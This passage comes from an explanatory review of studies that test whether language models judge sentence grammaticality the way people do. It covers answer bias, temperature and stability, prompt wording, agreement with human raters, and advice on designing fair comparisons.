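| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 59% | 60% | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 56% | 89% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 57% | 75% | 82% | 32% |

(The last two columns follow from the first two, because half the sentences were good.)

Guessing would give 50%. The second version of GPT-3 did well on good sentences mainly because it said "yes" to nearly everything.

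Dentella and colleagues measured stability by counting oscillations, which are answers that differ from the previous answer to the same sentence, and deviations, which are occurrences of the rarer answer. Five "yes" answers followed by five "no" answers make one oscillation and five deviations, while strict alternation makes nine oscillations and the same number of deviations. The models averaged 1.84 deviations out of a possible five. Taking each model's majority answer for each sentence raised the share of "yes" from 75% to 85%, so it did not remove the bias toward "yes".

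Eighty people judged the same sentences. They did much better than the models on the ungrammatical ones, and their answers, unlike the models', became more stable with repetition. But the stability test was easier for people, because each person judged only ten test sentences, ten times each, in about nine minutes, and could easily remember their earlier answers. The models' repeats were scattered among 800 questions.

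Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in the same journal with *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The grammatical sentence almost always had the higher probability, except in centre embedding, where people had also scored below chance (47.1%). The lower a sentence's surprisal (negative log probability) was relative to its partner's, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two versions of GPT-3.

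Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely and the researchers had coded their answers. So they repeated the test, giving the models the same instructions people had seen, to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four models. Both versions of GPT-3 stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the labels better than people did. Some of those labels were doubtful. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical.

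Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that Hu et al. had replaced judgements of single sentences with comparisons between two, and had added new sentences. This is a fair objection to the probability results. People also order two sentences more reliably than they rate one on a scale, and nobody had asked these participants to compare pairs. But the objection does not apply to the test with C and N, which used single sentences. That test suggests that the answer format caused much of the original bias, and that the low accuracy came largely from the oldest models.

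### Answers or probabilities

The two teams also disagreed about which method shows what a model has learned. Hu and colleagues argue that a question about grammar tests both whether the model has learned the rule and whether it has learned what "grammatically correct" means. People can follow a rule without being able to talk about it, and perhaps models can too.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) defended direct questions in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, a follow-up to their original study. They argue that researchers must translate a probability into a claim about language, whereas an answer is already linguistic behaviour, and that linguists have questioned people in this way for decades. Direct questions can also be used with models whose probabilities companies do not release, including ChatGPT-4.

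The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that the negative results of 2023 need strong qualification, but it relies on the same minimal-pair comparison and so adds no independent evidence. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) also gives some support for using probabilities. Its probability-based measure correlated at 0.54 to 0.80 with people's ratings of questions that extract a phrase from one half of a coordination, such as "What did Mary go to the shop and buy?"

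Direct questions can hide what a model has learned. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models asked to choose between two sentences often begin by paraphrasing them. One of its pairs contrasts "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" with the ungrammatical "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". A paraphrase that moves "only" removes the difference the model was asked to judge.

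But direct questions no longer always give the lower score. White and Arase found that an instruction-trained Gemma 4 model did far better on minimal pairs when they asked it about each sentence than when they compared sentence probabilities. For a model trained to hold conversations, the probability of a bare sentence may be a more artificial measure than the answer to a question.

### Newer models

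In a follow-up, Dentella and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard in September 2023 on four phenomena that earlier models had found hard. ChatGPT-4 was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It was right on 93.5% of grammatical sentences, so it must have been right on about two thirds of ungrammatical ones. Its answer changed from one repetition to the next 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people. The team thinks it possible but unlikely that larger models alone will remove the remaining differences.

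These models are now very old. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested 53 models released up to June 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, on 100 sentences in each of 30 languages. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect error detection. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored about 0.3 to 0.36, and 29 of the 53 scored at or below chance.

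Linguists wrote these sentences to mislead models, so the result does not necessarily show a lack of progress. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five less advanced models misjudged it, and the researchers then kept the hardest ones. Models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on a sample of sentences not selected for difficulty. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) tested models on a small set of teaching sentences. GPT-5 found all 39 grammatical errors, and five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, each found 38.

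The labels in M-GATE also follow official standards of correctness rather than speakers' judgements. The English items test constructions such as "it is important that he go" and dangling modifiers, and native speakers often make many of the errors. A model marked wrong for accepting one of these errors may still be judging the sentence as most people would.

A slight bias towards accepting sentences remains. Half of the M-GATE sentences contained an error, but the models reported one only 45% of the time. Accepting a sentence here meant answering "no", because the question was whether it had "any grammar or spelling issues", whereas in the 2023 study it meant answering "yes". Together, the two results suggest that models are biased towards accepting sentences rather than towards a particular word.

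However, other experiments did find that models prefer a particular word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models said "no" too often in English, whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. That could explain the M-GATE result even if the models were not lenient. On logic problems, *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that models were biased towards "yes", but towards "no" when the claims were about what must be true. A researcher who asks the question in only one direction cannot distinguish a preference for a word from a tendency to accept sentences.

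### What a repeated question measures

People taking a test for the second time may have forgotten their first answers, grown tired or thought of another meaning. A model asked the same question in a new session usually has no record of the first session and has not changed. It calculates the same probabilities for the possible answers, apart from small rounding differences, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

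A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest answer. If "yes" has probability *p* at temperature 1, and the only alternative is "no", then at temperature *T*:

probability of "yes" = *p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

The chance that two runs give different answers follows from this probability:

| Temperature | If "yes" has probability 0.6 at temperature 1 | If it has probability 0.9 |
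|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 21% | Almost 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The same model can therefore look unreliable or perfectly reliable, depending on a number the researcher chooses. This is partly why Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) left a test of stability out of *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*.

Frequent changes of answer at the default setting still show that the model is uncertain, because a model that gave the right answer a probability of 99% would hardly ever change it. Dentella and colleagues add that randomness should affect the wording of a model's answer, not whether the answer is "yes" or "no". That is a reasonable demand of a product people rely on, but it is less convincing as an argument about grammar, because speakers are unsure about some sentences too.

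Even at temperature 0, the answers are not perfectly repeatable. As Burkert and colleagues explain, the order in which the hardware adds up numbers depends on how many other requests it is processing. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which occasionally reverses the ranking of two almost equally likely words. If the model is writing out its reasoning, one different word can change the rest of it.

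When Burkert and colleagues ran their test three times at the default temperature, a model's best and worst accuracy in a language differed by a median of 22 percentage points. Random draws cannot explain so large a gap, since even answering by coin toss would give a range of only about ten points. The companies hosting the models may have changed the versions or settings between runs.

### A hundred runs are not a hundred speakers

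Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of how often it gives each answer to that wording, but does not show whether another wording would change the answer. Suppose that a model's rating of a contrast varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and between runs of one wording with a standard deviation of 0.8. A hundred runs of a single wording leave a typical error of 0.51, while a hundred runs divided equally among ten wordings leave an error of 0.18. Changing the wording, order and answer format is therefore a better equivalent of testing a person on another day than repeating the same wording.

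Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, show how repeated runs can mislead. They gave ChatGPT, in its version of February 2023, the sentences from the random sample of *Linguistic Inquiry* (by their count, 148 contrasts) in the same three tasks that people had done. Each item went through 50 separate sessions. These are the results on the 7-point scale, next to the researchers' reanalysis of the human ratings:

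| Test | Result | Speakers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-tailed | As published | 133 | 139 |
| | Reversal | 2 | 7 |
| | Not significant | 13 | 2 |
| Mixed model | As published | 129 | 111 |
| | Reversal | 0 | 2 |
| | Not significant | 19 | 35 |

ChatGPT rated eight sentences of each type 50 times each, giving 800 ratings per contrast. The ordinary test treated every run as new evidence and found a significant difference in all but two contrasts. The mixed model, which also took into account whether the difference held across the eight sentences, confirmed 28 fewer contrasts than the ordinary test, compared with four fewer for the speakers. ChatGPT's ratings apparently depended more on the particular words than the speakers' ratings did, and running each sentence 500 times would not have changed that.

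Asking several models is somewhat closer to asking several people than asking one model repeatedly is. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) examined ratings of generic sentences, which are sentences like "Tigers have stripes". When models estimated how common each feature was, the correlation with people's average estimates was 0.38 to 0.85 for single models and 0.79 to 0.87 for averages over groups of models. Averaging cancels errors that the models do not share. But models trained on much the same text probably share many errors, so ten models provide less evidence than ten independent speakers.

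### Stable answers that disagree with people

Several recent studies report high reliability for models' ratings, though none of them tested ordinary grammatical contrasts. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, had four open models rate 144 conditional statements from 0 to 100. One was "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", which is grammatical but odd. Each model rated each statement five times at temperature 1, and the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, this is:

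intraclass correlation = variance between statements / (variance between statements + variance between runs)

The statistic uses the usual definition of reliability, with differences between runs counted as error. With plain instructions, the reliability of the acceptability ratings ranged from 0.75 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 0.98 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model. The statistic can be calculated for a single run or for the average of several, and the two values can differ a lot. A value of 0.75 for an average of five runs would mean only 0.38 for one run.

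A change of prompt could matter more than these figures suggest. The larger Llama model's acceptability ratings were stable under both prompts, with a reliability of 0.92 with plain instructions and 0.88 when the prompt included three examples. But after allowing for how probable the conditionals were, the model rated those whose first half supported the second just one point higher than those with unrelated halves when given plain instructions, and 19 points higher when given the examples. Both estimates combine ratings of acceptability and probability. A researcher's conclusion about what the model responds to would therefore have depended on which prompt they used.

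*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found something similar for moral questions. When the researchers repeated prompts after two to four weeks, two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time. A third model, Luna, did so 85.6% of the time after three to 14 days. Reversing a question in another way produced differences at least ten times as large as those from repetition alone.

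Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, collected ratings of up to 687 Italian and English metaphors in two independent sessions. Through the programming interface, at temperature 0, the sessions correlated at 0.97 or more for all three GPT models. The researchers also removed most of the remaining randomness by averaging over the model's likeliest answers. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 gave a rating of 2 a probability of 0.768, a 3 a probability of 0.195 and a 1 a probability of 0.037, so the score was:

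2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158

This is close to the average that very many runs at temperature 1 would produce, so a near-perfect correlation between two sessions is unsurprising. In the ordinary chat window, where researchers cannot set the temperature, one model's correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.91.

Agreement with people's ratings was much lower than reliability, and higher reliability did not always bring closer agreement. GPT-3.5's ratings of how familiar Italian metaphors were had a reliability of 0.98 but correlated with people's ratings at only 0.20. GPT-4o's ratings were equally reliable and correlated with people's at 0.65. When GPT-4o-mini rated how easily English metaphors bring an image to mind, its ratings were less stable in the chat window than through the programming interface, but they agreed better with people's (0.56 against 0.42).

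The gap was even wider in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), where two small open models scored the quality of 300 short texts three times each. One model gave the same score all three times to 97% of the texts and the other to 92%, but their average scores correlated with those of nine people at only 0.28 and 0.34. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so noise in the human scores cannot explain the low correlations. Larger models would probably agree more with people, but their consistency would not be evidence that they do.

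### Which human errors models share

Earlier sentences can influence both people's and models' judgements, so Qiu and colleagues started a new session for every test item. This also kept ChatGPT from ceasing to follow the instructions partway through, as it sometimes had in earlier projects.

The order of the sentences can also affect a model's choice. In their forced-choice task, Qiu and colleagues put the unstarred sentence first in four of the eight pairs for each contrast and second in the other four. This cancels out any preference for the first sentence across the whole contrast. But each pair appeared in the same order in all 50 runs, so such a preference could still decide the result for a single pair. This may be one reason why ChatGPT's choices correlated with people's at only 0.39 across pairs, compared with 0.69 and 0.72 in the two rating tasks. In some pairs, ChatGPT chose the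 starred sentence more than 90% of the time, while over 90% of people chose the other. One of these starred sentences was "The teacher spoke together after class".

Models' ratings can also reflect how the models use numbers. The model ratings that Orth and colleagues collected clustered on a few of the scale's 101 values. In magnitude estimation, ChatGPT left a smaller gap between good and bad sentences than people did (0.91 against 1.06 in z-scores), while on the 7-point scale the gaps were almost identical. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model interprets some bad sentences as if they were correct, as people do when they overlook a missing word. But that should also have narrowed the gap on the 7-point scale, so the open-ended numbers in magnitude estimation probably contributed.

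Language models do not get bored or press the wrong key, but they sometimes fail to answer. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, GPT-5 returned nothing for 15 of 20 sentences when the researchers limited its output to 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words), because it had used them all on hidden reasoning. With a limit of 4,096, it answered 19. Counting empty replies as wrong judgements would therefore measure the effect of the token limit rather than the model's grammar.

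### Could models replace human raters?

Using language models could save much of the work of collecting ratings from people. According to Mangiaterra and colleagues, large sets of word ratings have needed 800 to 2,000 participants and six to 15 weeks of work. They tested whether a model's ratings could replace people's in an analysis of how quickly readers decide that a metaphor makes sense. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted these decisions almost as well as human ratings did. For brain responses, familiarity ratings from models were predictive at some electrode positions but not at others where human ratings were, and imageability ratings were not predictive at all. The researchers conclude that models, especially larger ones, can replace or supplement human raters, but it seems safer to use them only as a supplement.

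In forced choice with a mixed model, ChatGPT confirmed 131 of the 148 grammatical contrasts (89%) and speakers confirmed 135 (91%). Both rates are high, but they do not show whether ChatGPT and speakers confirmed the same contrasts. The 17 that ChatGPT failed to confirm could include all 13 that speakers failed to confirm, or none of them, so the two could agree on as many as 144 contrasts (97%) or as few as 118 (80%). A linguist who wants to know which published judgements are doubtful needs the agreement on individual contrasts.

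It is also unclear whose judgements a model would replace. Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate seven sentences from 1 to 7. It gave "Rats rats rat rat rats" a 2, and people gave the very similar "Dogs dogs dog dogs" an average of 2.08. When the researchers asked for the ratings that "professional linguists would provide", the model gave the rats sentence a 7. It did not always imitate a linguist well, since it also gave a 7 to "The student the teacher the school had hired saw Kelly", which is missing a verb. Qiu and colleagues had told ChatGPT to "serve as a linguist", an instruction the human speakers never received. Some of its agreement with published judgements may come from that role, or from articles in its training data.

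An average also hides disagreement between speakers. In the PNAS data on sentences where "themselves" refers to one person, one group of participants rejected the mismatch and another accepted everything. If half of a model's runs return "yes", that could match the overall share of people who accept such a sentence, but the runs cannot show that there are two groups or who belongs to them. Mangiaterra and colleagues accept that studies of individual differences still need people, and cite evidence that models' ratings resemble those of young adults more than those of other groups.

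Language models would be most useful as substitute raters for languages with few available speakers, but these are the languages in which models perform worst. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into another language and back, and scored from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning survived. German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Scores correlated strongly with a language's share of the text on the web (r = 0.86 on a logarithmic scale). The test measured translation rather than grammar, but the results give little reason to trust a model's judgement of a subtle contrast in Fijian.

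For now, a model seems most useful before an experiment, to find ambiguous words or unintended readings in the test sentences. Using a model instead of speakers is hardest to justify for disputed contrasts, where the linguist cannot tell whether its answers reflect usage or the published literature.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should receive the same instructions and do the task under similar conditions. In a comprehension experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, 60 people who could look back at a statement while answering a question about it were right 85% of the time. Another 60, who could not look back, were right 73% of the time. GPT-4 scored 81%, so whether it did better than people depended on whether they could look back. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* likewise warns that extra demands in a task can hide an ability, so poor performance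 does not prove a lack of competence.

Models and people should also make the same kind of judgement. If a model's score comes from comparing two sentences, the human score should come from the same comparison. To test whether a model can recognise a bad sentence shown alone, both the model and the human participants should judge single sentences.

Each contrast needs several pairs of sentences, preferably new ones, since the model may have seen published examples with their labels. The experimenter should both vary the prompt and repeat it. With eight pairs, both orders, five wordings and three runs of each combination, a contrast takes 240 questions, which costs little with most models. The results should show separately how much the answers change between runs, wordings, orders and pairs, because a single figure for stability could look high when runs are nearly identical, even if wording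 has a large effect. For yes-no questions, "yes" should mean that the sentence is acceptable in some wordings and unacceptable in others. The report should also give the exact model version, the date and the temperature, so that readers can tell whether a later difference comes from the model or the method.

Finally, researchers should compare the model's score with a measure of human reliability. One way is to compare each speaker with the average of all the others, and then compare the model with human averages based on the same number of people. This shows whether the model differs from the group more than an ordinary speaker does. If the experiment also measures stability, some speakers should return to answer reworded questions in a new order, so that people and the model are tested on the same changes.
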